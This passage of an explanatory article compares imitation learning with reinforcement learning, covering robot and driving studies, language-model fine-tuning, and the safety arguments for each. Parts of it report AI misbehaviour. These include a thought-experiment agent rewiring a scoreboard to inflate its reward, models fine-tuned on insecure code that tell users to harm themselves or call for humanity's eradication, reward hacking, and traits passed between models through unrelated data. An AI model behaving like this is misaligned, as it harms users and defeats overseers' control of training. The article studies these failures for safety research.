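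Physical Intelligence also varied the number of training homes. Performance in new environments improved as the number grew, and with 104 locations it was close to that of a policy trained on data from the test environments. Leaving out the data from other robots made the policy worse. These results are good evidence that systems trained by imitation can cope with unfamiliar rooms when the data are broad enough, but they don't isolate the homes' contribution, because the model also benefited from a lot of other data.

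Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of variety more carefully in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. They collected over 40,000 demonstrations across many environments and objects, then tested the resulting policies in more than 15,000 real-world rollouts. Adding environments and objects helped much more than adding demonstrations in the same ones, which made little difference once each environment had enough. Four people could collect enough data in an afternoon for policies on two tasks to succeed about 90 per cent of the time in new environments with new objects.

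In the study, performance in new environments followed roughly a *power law*, in which multiplying the number of training environments by a fixed factor shrinks the remaining error by a fixed factor, so adding environments keeps reducing the error but never eliminates it. If, for illustration, the error halved whenever the number of environments quadrupled, going from 10 to 40 environments would reduce an error of 40 per cent to 20 per cent, but reducing it to 5 per cent would take 640 environments, and to 1.25 per cent would take 10,240.

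The law also applies only to new environments that resemble the training ones. A robot that has worked in 100 homes has seen many kinds of kitchen, but perhaps no ship's galley, and the curve can't be used to predict how well it would do there. Yoon and Seo suggest widening coverage cheaply with recordings from novices and imperfect programs, but they don't expect this to cover everything.

Broad pretraining evidently doesn't guarantee robustness after developers fine-tune a model on a narrow set of tasks. The π0.5 model that cleaned unfamiliar kitchens belongs to the same family as two models fine-tuned this way. One failed on LIBERO-PRO when objects moved too far. The other, tested by Shi and colleagues, was fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations, and its success fell to 25 per cent with new objects. It's hard to say how much robustness the fine-tuning took away, because nobody tested the same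 policy on the same changes before and after it.

Some of the newer home robots are trained with more than imitation, so their performance doesn't show what imitation alone can do. Physical Intelligence's π*0.6, for example, also learns from its own experience in use and from experts' corrections.

### Closed-loop driving

In an *open-loop* test of a driving policy, software compares the policy's choices with what a human driver did in a recording. The policy's mistakes don't affect the situations it faces next, so the test can't reveal compounding error. A *closed-loop* test measures the policy in rollouts.

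Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, tested driving policies in closed-loop simulation for *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), by Lu, Fu and colleagues. They trained the policies on more than 100,000 miles of human driving in cities and sorted the test scenarios by how likely a collision was. Imitation did well in the easy scenarios, which were common in the recordings. In the most difficult ones, a policy that combined imitation with simple rewards for safe driving failed over 38 per cent less often than imitation alone. The comparison is relatively clean because both policies learned from the same recordings. But the difficult scenarios were rare events in ordinary city traffic, so the result is better evidence about rare situations than about new cities or countries.

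*RAD* (2025) made a similar comparison with simulated camera images. Its developers reconstructed real streets as three-dimensional scenes, so a policy could leave the recorded path and still receive realistic images. They first trained the policy on human driving, then combined reinforcement learning with continued imitation. In scenes absent from training, it collided about a third as often as policies trained by imitation alone. This advantage is again hard to attribute to the reward alone, because the policy also had extra practice.

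A policy can also learn to drive without any human recordings. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained one in a simulator called Gigaflow, where copies of the policy drove among one another for 1.6 billion kilometres, about 10,000 times the distance in Waymo's recordings. It outperformed earlier systems on three driving benchmarks, including some built from recordings of real traffic, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the learning method from the effect of more experience. The policy also received the positions of roads and vehicles directly and didn't have to recognise them in camera images, which removes a major source of environment shift.

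These experiments show that imitation alone is less safe than imitation with practice. But none of them repeats the simplest test from Codevilla and colleagues, which trained a policy in one town and tested it in another with different weather, so they don't give an up-to-date figure for how much worse a purely cloned driver performs somewhere new.

### Changing the rules for a language model

For language models, the best-known claim is the title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning and RL is reinforcement learning). In one task, a card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the instructions included the new values. In a second task, the model followed directions through city streets, which used compass directions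 such as "north" during training and "left" and "right" in the test.

The text versions of the two tasks gave these success rates under the new rules:

| Task | Starting model | After more supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Street directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning almost destroyed an ability the model already had, because the model learned to give compass directions whatever the instructions said. The robots that fetched the soup when asked for tomato sauce behaved in much the same way.

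A strength of the comparison is that both methods used the same starting model and the same training rule, but they received different information. In reinforcement learning, a program checked the model's answers and the model could try again, so its training included its own mistakes and how to revise them. The demonstrations showed correct answers under one fixed rule, so a model could fit them perfectly without ever reading the rule.

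Later work suggests that the fixed rule caused much of the failure. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) varied the instructions during supervised fine-tuning on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The model then had to read the instructions to predict the right answer, and it followed new ones much better. Including the reasoning in the demonstrations also helped with harder problems, such as larger puzzles or an extra card. With both changes, supervised fine-tuning did as well as reinforcement learning or better. This is strong evidence against blaming the failure on imitation in general, at least on these small tasks. It also agrees with the finding from robots that variety in the demonstrations matters more than their number. It remains unclear what happens when the test changes something that the designer did not think to vary.

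*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), where OOD stands for "out of distribution", questions the other half of the claim. It tested models throughout training instead of comparing only the final versions. Performance on unfamiliar problems rose early in supervised fine-tuning and then fell. Reinforcement learning afterwards mostly restored the lost performance and did not raise it much beyond the earlier peak. A developer could in principle keep the version from that peak, but would need a set of unfamiliar problems to find it, because the loss on familiar data didn't show when the peak occurred.

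## In what ways is imitation safer than learning from reward?

A success rate treats all failures alike, whether a robot misses a cup or hits the person reaching for one. The argument that imitation is safer than reinforcement learning concerns harm, and it combines three claims:

- Training needs no dangerous experiments.
- There is no written reward for the system to exploit.
- The system's behaviour stays close to what people do.

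A method can have one of these advantages without the others. GAIL, for example, needs no written reward, but its policy has to practise.

### Training without dangerous experiments

In an interview that Wiblin and Harris published, Christian says that reinforcement learning researchers often "throw away everything that the agent did" before it became an expert. Outside the laboratory, that early period matters too. Children, for example, can hurt themselves and others while they learn. Behaviour cloning avoids this danger during training, because software can fit a car's driving policy to recordings while the car is parked.

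Imitation's safety advantage applies to training but not to the whole of development. If the task is dangerous, the expert who demonstrates it takes the risk. Few people will skid a car on purpose to provide an example, so the recordings tend to leave out the situations where mistakes matter most. Developers also have to let the policy act to find out how good it is, since Baker and colleagues found that training loss did not reliably predict performance. Cloning therefore postpones the first risky drive until testing. DAgger loses part of the advantage because it runs half-trained policies.

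Reinforcement learning can also avoid real accidents by using a simulator or recorded data. For example, Apple trained driving policies in the Gigaflow simulator, where they crashed only simulated cars. Cloning has a clear advantage here mainly when nobody can simulate the task well enough.

### No written reward to exploit

Christian describes a thought experiment in which a basketball-playing agent gets a reward for a high score. A reasonably intelligent agent would get good at basketball, but a superintelligent one would learn that the score is only an electrical current in the scoreboard and would rewire the board to show 9,999. An agent trained to imitate players would leave the scoreboard alone unless someone in the demonstrations had tampered with it.

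Cloning minimises a loss that compares the policy's predictions with a fixed recording, which the policy's actions can't change. A reward depends on what happens in the world, so an agent can raise it by changing the world in ways the designer didn't intend. Cloning can still reach a low loss in an unwanted way, as with the car that braked whenever its dashboard light came on. That policy may be dangerous, but training did not push it to seek out situations in which it would score well.

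Imitation can still produce systems that exploit a flawed measure of success. GAIL uses reinforcement learning to raise the score that a discriminator gives the policy, so the policy may learn to fool the discriminator instead of copying the expert. A system can also copy people who exploit their employers' targets. If call-centre workers hang up on difficult callers to keep their average call short, a system cloned from their calls will tend to hang up too, although nobody gave it the target.

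### Staying close to what people do

Reinforcement learning can discover strategies that no person has tried, which is useful in Go but less desirable on a public road. A driving policy trained to copy human drivers is not rewarded for finding such strategies. If nobody in the recordings drives on the pavement, nothing in the training encourages the policy to do so.

However, the policy's behaviour stays close to the expert's only where it has learned that behaviour well. On an unfamiliar road, or after a mistake of its own, it may do something that no driver would. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, describe both kinds of distribution shift as significant safety risks. Their method for drones trains the policy to match both the expert's actions and how those actions change with the drone's state. A second controller compensates for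 disturbances that were absent from the demonstrations. They also add a safety term to the loss, because an ordinary copying loss penalises a ten-centimetre error the same beside a wall as in open sky.

Even a good copy may give little protection against rare accidents. If the policy departs from the expert in at most a fraction q of runs, an accident that happens in a fraction p of the expert's runs can happen in up to p + q of the policy's. In the earlier example based on the proof by Foster and colleagues, 1,000 demonstrations kept q below 1.7 per cent. If the expert crashes once in a million runs, the policy could crash about 17,000 times as often without violating that guarantee. Reducing q to one in a million would take about 17 million demonstrations by the same calculation. These figures assume the worst case, in which every departure from the expert causes a crash, but most departures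 are harmless.

### An imitator that asks when unsure

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator with a different kind of guarantee, which limits how likely it is to cause events that would be unlikely if the expert were acting. Earlier theory assumed that the learner could start again after each run. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption, giving the example of a salesperson who emails clients and can't restart a relationship after ruining it.

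The imitator begins with a list of possible models of the expert. Each model is a complete policy π with a starting weight w(π), which expresses how plausible it is before any evidence. Whenever the expert acts, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. It doesn't update on its own actions, which avoids the mistake, described by Ortega and colleagues, of treating one's own choice as evidence. At each step, it does the following:

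1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps the leading ones. A model stays if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it, where α is a small number that the designer chooses.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these models gives.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability.
4. With whatever probability is left over, it asks the expert to act instead.

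At a road junction, with α set to 1 per cent, the calculation might look like this:

| Model | Weight | Left | Right | Straight on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| B | 30% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| C | 9.99% | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| D | 0.01% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Lowest among A, B and C | | 50% | 20% | 10% |

Model D has too little weight to count. The lowest probabilities add up to 80 per cent, so the imitator asks 20 per cent of the time. With a much smaller α, model D would count too, and the imitator would ask 80 per cent of the time.

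If one of the leading models is exactly right about the expert, the imitator never chooses an action by itself with a higher probability than the expert would, so it can't choose an action that the expert would never take. Cohen and colleagues assume that the list of models contains the true one, so the models can't all be wrong at once, as EnsembleDAgger's policies can.

### What the theorem guarantees

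Let θ be the probability that the imitator asks the expert to choose at a given step. If the expert would take an action with probability P, the imitator takes it by itself with probability at most P. Asking adds θP, so the total probability that the action is taken is at most (1 + θ)P.

Over many steps, these factors multiply. If the probabilities of asking along some sequence of events add up to 3, that sequence is at most e³ (about 20) times as likely as it would be with the expert in control. A sequence with a one-in-a-million chance under the expert would then have at most about a one-in-50,000 chance.

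The proof therefore has to show that asking becomes rare and that the true model stays among the leading ones. If the true model's starting weight is w, it always stays among them with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. With w at 1 in 1,000 and α at 1 in 100,000, that is 99 per cent. The limit on asking, for a task with |A| possible actions, is

E[Σ θ³] ≤ s, where s = |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

The sum runs over an unlimited number of steps, so it can stay finite only if θ shrinks towards zero. Even then, the imitator may never completely stop asking.

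The main theorem combines these results. Let p be the probability of some bad event within t steps if the expert acts throughout. Let q be the probability that the event happens under the imitator while the true model remains among the leading ones. The proof shows that

q × exp(−(t²s/q)^(1/3)) ≤ p

The left side grows with q, so a small enough p forces q to be small as well.

This guarantee holds even if losses have no maximum. Ross and Bagnell's bound for cloning assumes that the loss at each step is at most 1, but the harm from a real disaster has no obvious upper limit. Cohen and colleagues argue that people keep the chance of most truly devastating events below 1 per cent. An imitator that keeps unlikely events unlikely would therefore avoid many disasters that nobody had thought to list.

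The guarantee is numerically much weaker than this suggests. With only two possible actions, a starting weight of one half for the true model, an α of 1 per cent and 100 steps, the formula puts q below 1 only if p is less than about 10⁻⁴⁶⁰⁰, so it gives no useful limit for a one-in-a-million crash. The guarantee is strongest for things the expert would never do. Their probability stays at zero as long as the true model is among the leading ones. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether a better bound is possible.

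In a small simulation, the imitator did far better than the formula requires. It stood in for a travel agent recommending restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation specified four features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star, and the agent chose each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. This gives 3¹², or 531,441, possible models. A client quit if the recommendations clearly stopped following the pattern that client wanted.

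Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients wanted a recommendation in three steps out of eight, so the imitator asked in about 4 per cent of those steps. The theoretical limit on the sum of θ³ would be about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all the models started with equal weight, but the sum can't exceed the number of steps.

### Why nobody can run it as it stands

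The list of models must contain the expert's exact policy. To make this plausible, Cohen and colleagues suggest listing every program that computes a policy and giving shorter programs more weight. But some programs never produce an answer, and no general procedure can identify them all, so nobody could calculate the weights.

Limiting the list to programs that run in linear time (time proportional to the length of their input) makes the imitator computable in principle, but still far too slow to use. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible programs of 100 bits, and a useful model of a person would surely be much longer. A practical version would have to use a short list of neural networks, none of which would match a real driver exactly. Cohen and colleagues admit that their assumption of an exact match on the list is often unrealistic. They think an approximate model might be enough, but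 they haven't proved it.

The theorem also requires the designer to set α below the true model's starting weight, which is normally unknown. Neither the world nor the expert may react to whether the expert or the imitator chose an action, so the guarantee would fail if other drivers behaved differently around a car they knew was driving itself. The expert must also be ready to act whenever the imitator hands over control, for as long as the system runs.

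### Copying people's faults

The theorem does not protect against harm that the expert often causes, and a more accurate copy reproduces the expert's faults more accurately. In Christian's hiring example, suppose the company's recruiters in the 1990s interviewed 30 per cent of well-qualified men but 15 per cent of equally qualified women. A screening tool that minimises log loss on their decisions learns those two probabilities, so it ranks all of those men above all of those women. If the company then interviews only the applicants with the highest predicted chance of an interview, the tool discriminates more than the recruiters did.

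Christian thinks imitation suits a changing world less well. Wiblin supports this by pointing to tradition, which served people well when life changed little between generations but is now more often left over from conditions that no longer exist. A model trained to imitate a recruiter from the 1990s will keep recruiting that way until someone supplies newer examples. The imitator designed by Cohen and colleagues can go on learning, but it would detect a change in the expert's behaviour only if its leading models disagreed enough to make it query the expert.

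Reinforcement learning can have the same fault. A reward based on the company's old performance reviews would repeat any prejudice in them.

### Narrow examples and broad changes

Training a language model on bad examples in one area can make it behave badly in others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on answers that contained code with security holes. The models then sometimes gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists examples such as telling users to electrocute themselves, suggesting violence as a quick way to get money, and calling for the eradication of humanity.

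Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. It counts against the claim that imitators stay close to what their experts do, because none of the fine-tuning examples demonstrated such answers. Giordani's *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a public programming model. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. The effect therefore seems to depend on the context that made the insecure code acceptable, as well as on the code itself.

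Domingues and colleagues measured the effect more widely. They fine-tuned eight public models on each of 13 datasets, using the ordinary imitation loss on the example answers. They then tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out questions from the subject of the training data. If a model behaves badly in a fraction r of its answers before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, the shift is

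(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 20 to 60 per cent is therefore a shift of 0.5. The averages over all behaviours and datasets were these:

| Model | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |

For 12 of the datasets, the team also trained models on the same prompts with good answers. These models hardly shifted, which is strong evidence that the bad answers caused the change.

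Insecure code, the original example, turned out to be one of the weaker ones. On the eight questions that Betley and colleagues used, the public models trained on incorrect financial advice gave misaligned answers 18 per cent of the time on average. The figure for models trained on insecure code was 0.00, although they had become more discriminatory on the broader test.

The ranking of models is less certain than the effect itself. Each combination had only one training run, and other language models graded the answers. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect reduced ability. The result for Qwen3.8-27B may be near zero because the fine-tuning method left part of its unusual architecture unchanged.

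### Competing explanations

One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a malicious character, or *persona*, that the model learned to represent in pretraining. The main evidence is that separately trained misaligned models had similar patterns of internal activity, and that suppressing these patterns reduced the bad behaviour. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points out that similar patterns needn't come from the same components. Giordani's explanation is instead that fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training.

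Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the bad behaviour simply spreads to prompts that resemble the training data. They measured how close each test prompt was to the training prompts in the model's internal activity before harmful fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, closer prompts drew more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

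They also changed the format of the examples while keeping the content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into computer code. This reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5 per cent on average. In a test of the shared patterns, one model gave misaligned answers 4.48 per cent of the time after training on bad medical advice. Suppressing its own misalignment pattern reduced that rate to 1.30 per cent, but suppressing the pattern from a version trained on insecure code surprisingly raised it to 15.28 per cent.

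These results are good evidence against a single evil persona behind every case, but they don't exclude several personas that depend on the data. The correlation also needs some caution, because Li and colleagues reported the best-performing layer of each network, and the automatic grader's scores correlated with human ones at only about 0.6. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. They also tried different learning schedules, but none clearly kept the model better behaved while fitting the examples equally well.

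It is also uncertain how long the change lasts. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately, but much of this effect came from the good and bad answers differing in length. After the experimenters equalised the lengths, they could repeatedly make the same model misaligned and then aligned again.

Domingues and colleagues cite work in which reinforcement learning also produced emergent misalignment, after models learned to exploit flaws in how their tasks were scored. The evidence above therefore doesn't by itself favour reward over imitation.

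### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Removing every bad example may not prevent such problems, because a model can pick up a trait from data that never mentions it, as Cloud and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a teacher model to love a certain animal, then had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything except properly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student sometimes named the teacher's animal as its own favourite. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family, and for some animals in the public model Qwen2.5-7B.

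*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied the conditions for this transfer. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that reduces how many numbers must be trained. It keeps the original weights fixed and adds a correction to them, built from two much smaller tables of numbers. Its *rank* sets the size of these tables. For a weight table of 1,000 by 1,000, a correction of rank 8 requires training 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

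In one experiment, the teacher loved wolves. During fine-tuning, the student's input began with Qwen's default *system prompt*, a short instruction that tells the model that it is Qwen, a helpful assistant. The untrained student's answers mentioned wolves 8.9 per cent of the time. After training, the rates were:

| System prompt in the test | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
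| None | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.7% |

The preference mostly disappeared when the prompt changed, and it did not transfer at all when the team retrained all the weights. For some animals, activating the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect.

Another proposal for how the numbers carry the trait is that tokens are entangled inside the model, so making certain numbers more likely also makes "wolf" more likely. A different study traced the transfer to the places where teacher and student would have chosen different numbers, and found that leaving those tokens out of training removed the transfer. These explanations may be compatible with the LoRA results, which mainly concern when the transfer occurs.

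Nief and colleagues conclude that the channel is fragile. Their evidence is good for the public models they tested, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so they couldn't check whether the same explanation applies to the GPT models. A fragile channel can still do harm, because LoRA is a common method and a chatbot often keeps the same system prompt in training and in use. A developer who trains one model on another's outputs therefore has to test how the student behaves, since reading the examples may not reveal what it will learn from them.

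## Can an imitator surpass its teacher and stay safe?

Copying an expert's action perfectly can still be a mistake if the learner can't do what the expert does next. Kasparov describes chess players who have this problem. They memorise openings, but games rarely follow earlier ones for long, so the memorised moves soon run out. Athenarium, a blog about books, quotes him as saying that recollection "is useless without understanding".

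Here the learner gets into trouble by following the demonstrations, whereas in compounding error it does so by departing from them. A weaker chess player, for example, might do better with a quiet opening that no master would choose.

### Starting what you won't finish

According to SuperSummary, Christian connects this problem with a dispute in ethics between *possibilism* and *actualism*. Holly Smith raised the issue in the 1970s, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave the standard example in 1986. In it, Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a book. He is able to accept the invitation and write the review, which would be the best outcome, but if he accepts, he will in fact keep putting it off and no review will appear. If he declines, someone less qualified will write an adequate one.

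A possibilist says he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to him. The usual complaint is that following this advice leaves the journal with no review. An actualist says he ought to decline, because of what would happen if he accepted. Critics usually object that this view excuses people from their duties because of their own faults.

Suppose a cloned car is stuck behind a lorry on a two-lane road. The expert would pull out, accelerate and pull back in. Say that overtaking successfully is worth 1 point, staying behind the lorry is worth 0, and getting stuck in the oncoming lane costs 100. Possibilism advises the car to pull out if it is able to finish. Actualism asks what the car will do once it has pulled out. If it finishes with probability p, pulling out is worth

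p × 1 − (1 − p) × 100

which is positive only if p is above about 99 per cent.

Actualism and possibilism agree about a learner that can't finish the manoeuvre, since possibilism only recommends what is possible. It is less clear whether a neural network "can" finish, because some setting of its weights would complete the manoeuvre but the weights it has may not. A designer doesn't need to decide whether the car is to blame, and the harm depends on what the car actually does, so actualism gives the more useful advice.

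Plain cloning copies the first step whether or not the learner can manage the rest, so it follows neither view. DAgger may not help either, since an expert who would finish overtaking will label the image "pull out". Some reinforcement learning methods can help because they rate the first step by how the learner's own attempts ended. Others, such as Q-learning, rate it by the best continuation the learner has found, which is closer to possibilism.

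### Outplaying the players it copied

The opposite worry is that an imitator will never be better than its expert. Christian traces it to Arthur Samuel, who wrote a checkers program at IBM in the 1950s. The program could beat Samuel by combining the strategies he had given it better than he did, but it could not come up with its own.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a simple version of the limit. If several experts supply equal shares of the data and the imitator copies their combined probabilities exactly, its average reward in any given set of situations equals the average of the experts' rewards. It therefore can't exceed the best expert's average reward in those situations.

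An imitator can surpass its teachers by choosing their most common action instead of copying their probabilities exactly. Suppose five chess players face five equally common kinds of position, and each player always errs in a different kind. Each player finds the best move 80 per cent of the time, and so does an imitator that copies their combined move probabilities exactly. But in every kind of position four of the five players choose the best move, so an imitator that always picks the most common move is right every time.

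Software can move a policy gradually towards the most common action by lowering the policy's *temperature*, τ. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If there are only two possible moves and one has an 80 per cent probability, that probability rises to 94 per cent at a temperature of 0.5 and to practically 100 per cent at 0.1.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained networks of 50 million parameters to predict the next character in written records of games from the website Lichess. They trained one network only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. They never gave the networks a board, the rules or the players' ratings. The networks then played 300 games each against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and lost any game in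 which they failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

At a temperature of 0.001, the first two networks reached ratings of around 1500. Zhang and colleagues put the first one at about 1450, roughly 450 points above the best players in its training data. By the standard rating formula, it should score about 93 per cent against them.

They also had Stockfish assess the first network's moves at different temperatures, in positions from 100 games:

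| Temperature | Average chance of winning after the move | Chose Stockfish's favourite move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.80% | 22.61% |
| 0.75 | 38.79% | 25.08% |
| 0.001 | 39.95% | 29.61% |

The average gain per move looks small because changing the temperature made little difference in most positions. In a few positions, it raised the chance of winning by more than 5 percentage points, presumably by preventing a blunder.

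The third network did not surpass the players it imitated. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player plays like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not play like a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. The stronger players' moves also varied less in the common positions that the team could measure, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

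Averaging removes only the mistakes that experts don't share. If the example had a sixth kind of position, in which only one of the five players finds the best move, the majority would always be wrong there and would score five in six overall, the same as that player. With a seventh kind in which only that same player finds the best move, the majority would do worse than that player. Picking the most common action therefore suppresses rare insights along with rare blunders. Zhang and colleagues say they have shown that errors can be removed, and give no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

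They also found that lower temperatures improved language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. This result supports the idea that errors can cancel out in language, but they didn't compare the models with the people whose writing the models learned from.

### Imitating your own second thoughts

AlphaGo first learned by imitating human players. DeepMind's 2016 paper gives the size of the training database as about 30 million positions, though Christian recalls something like 50 million in the interview with Wiblin and Harris. The trained network predicted the human's move 57 per cent of the time in games it hadn't seen. DeepMind then improved the network by reinforcement learning, having it play earlier versions of itself. The improved network won more than 80 per cent of its games against the one trained only by imitation.

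AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to AlphaGo, used no human games. It still learned by imitation, but the expert was a slower version of itself. Its network gives each move in a position an initial probability. A search program then follows the promising moves several turns ahead, using the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. Training adjusts the network to predict the result of the search.

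Suppose the network initially gives a move a probability of 20 per cent. The search examines 1,600 lines of play and, because the move turns out to be better than the network estimated, 1,200 of them start with that move. That is 75 per cent of the lines, so 75 per cent becomes the network's new target for the move. The next search starts from better estimates, so the same amount of searching reaches further. Christian describes the program as trying to predict the results of its own deliberation.

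After three days of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained the same kind of network on human games. That network predicted strong players' moves better, but the self-taught one was beating it within a day. In a 2021 foreword to *How Life Imitates Chess* (Kasparov and Greengard, 2007), Kasparov makes a similar point about AlphaZero, a related program that defeated a top chess program after working out its own values from millions of games against itself.

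An imitator can therefore go far beyond human play if its expert keeps improving. In Go, the expert improves because the search can use the rules to determine who has won, so the rules act as a written reward. This is harmless in Go because winning is all the designers want from the program, but no such rule exists for driving well or giving good advice.

### Putting a person in the loop

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, propose a similar loop for tasks that have no rule for success. A person with several copies of the model as assistants takes the place of the search. They call the method *iterated amplification*, and Christian uses the longer name *iterated distillation and amplification*. It repeats four steps:

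1. The person receives a question and breaks it into easier ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer the easier questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Training adjusts the model to give that final answer directly, without the person's help.

At first the model's answers are useless, so it learns from what the person can do alone. Once it can answer simple questions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and the model learns to answer those too.

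One of their test problems amounts to a card puzzle. Someone repeatedly shuffles 64 cards in exactly the same way, and the task is to find where a given card will be after 64 shuffles. This can be split into two questions, where the card is after 32 shuffles and where a card starting from that place is after 32 more. Halving six times leads to questions about a single shuffle, whose answers anyone can look up.

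In this and four other puzzles, the model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split and combine questions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. This is encouraging for the training method, which could easily have been unstable. It provides little evidence about human judgement, because a short program split the questions instead of a person. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people can break up real problems in this way.

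Errors may also build up. Suppose the model gets 1 per cent of the one-shuffle questions wrong, and each round of training adds another 1 per cent. When a question depends on two smaller ones, a wrong answer to either can make the final answer wrong. The error rate could then be as high as 3 per cent after one doubling, 7 per cent after two and 63 per cent after five. The puzzles show that this needn't happen, but it is harder for a person to notice a wrong answer about economic policy than for a program to check a card's position.

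The safety argument for amplification is that nobody writes down a reward. The goal is implicit in how the person divides questions and combines answers, and the model learns the goal and the skill together. This holds for *imitative amplification*, which *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines as repeatedly training a model to imitate a person who has access to that model. But Christiano and colleagues suspect that many important applications would instead involve learning a reward from the person and the assistants, then training the model to maximise it. The model could then exploit mistakes in that reward.

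### Reward training on a leash

Most language model developers train a model first by imitation and then by reward. Robot developers have begun to do the same, as Physical Intelligence did with π*0.6. Rewards can reinforce behaviour that is better than anything in the demonstrations, which is how the Minecraft policy came to make iron pickaxes more often than people did, but they can also reinforce behaviour that nobody wanted.

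To limit this, developers often add a KL penalty, as the Minecraft team did. The reference policy is usually the model as it was before reward training. Leaving out the discount that some versions apply to later rewards, the quantity that training maximises is

expected total reward − α × D_KL(π ‖ β)

where π is the new policy, β is the reference and α sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence is the same measure as in on-policy distillation, with the reference in place of the teacher. With logarithms to base 2, it comes out in bits. Suppose the reference gives some act a probability of one in a million. Raising that probability costs the following:

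| New probability of the act | Cost in bits |
|---|---|
| One in a million | 0 |
| 1% | 0.12 |
| 10% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 9.0 |
| 100% | 19.9 |

If the reference gives an act a probability of one in a million, making that act certain incurs a penalty of log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits. If the reference gives the act a probability of zero, allowing any chance of it makes the penalty infinite. This is the penalty's main attraction for safety.

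In a long task, a policy may easily be able to use 20 bits on one act without exceeding its allowance. Even an average allowance of 0.1 bits per token adds up to 20 bits over a 200-token answer. The policy also incurs the penalty only once, while the benefit can continue. If the penalty is 0.1 points of reward per bit, the policy loses 2 points. If the act then adds 0.1 points to every later reply, the policy recovers that loss after 20 replies.

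*Bayesian Controller Fusion* (2021), a paper on robot control, warned that the penalty provides limited safety guarantees while a robot is learning. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that when a language model trains on an imperfect copy of the true reward, the true reward first rises and then falls as the model moves away from its reference.

### When the reference is itself a copy

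Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) also point out, in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, that a designer wants to keep the policy close to the human expert, but the reference is only a learned prediction of that expert.

Suppose the expert would never perform a certain act, but the predictor gives it a probability of one in a million because its data can't quite rule it out. The predictor is still an excellent model of the expert, with a divergence of less than two millionths of a bit. A policy that always performs the act diverges from the predictor by about 20 bits, but its divergence from the expert is infinite. Imitation training keeps the predictor close to the expert, and the penalty limits how far the policy can move from the predictor, but neither limits how far the policy can move from the expert.

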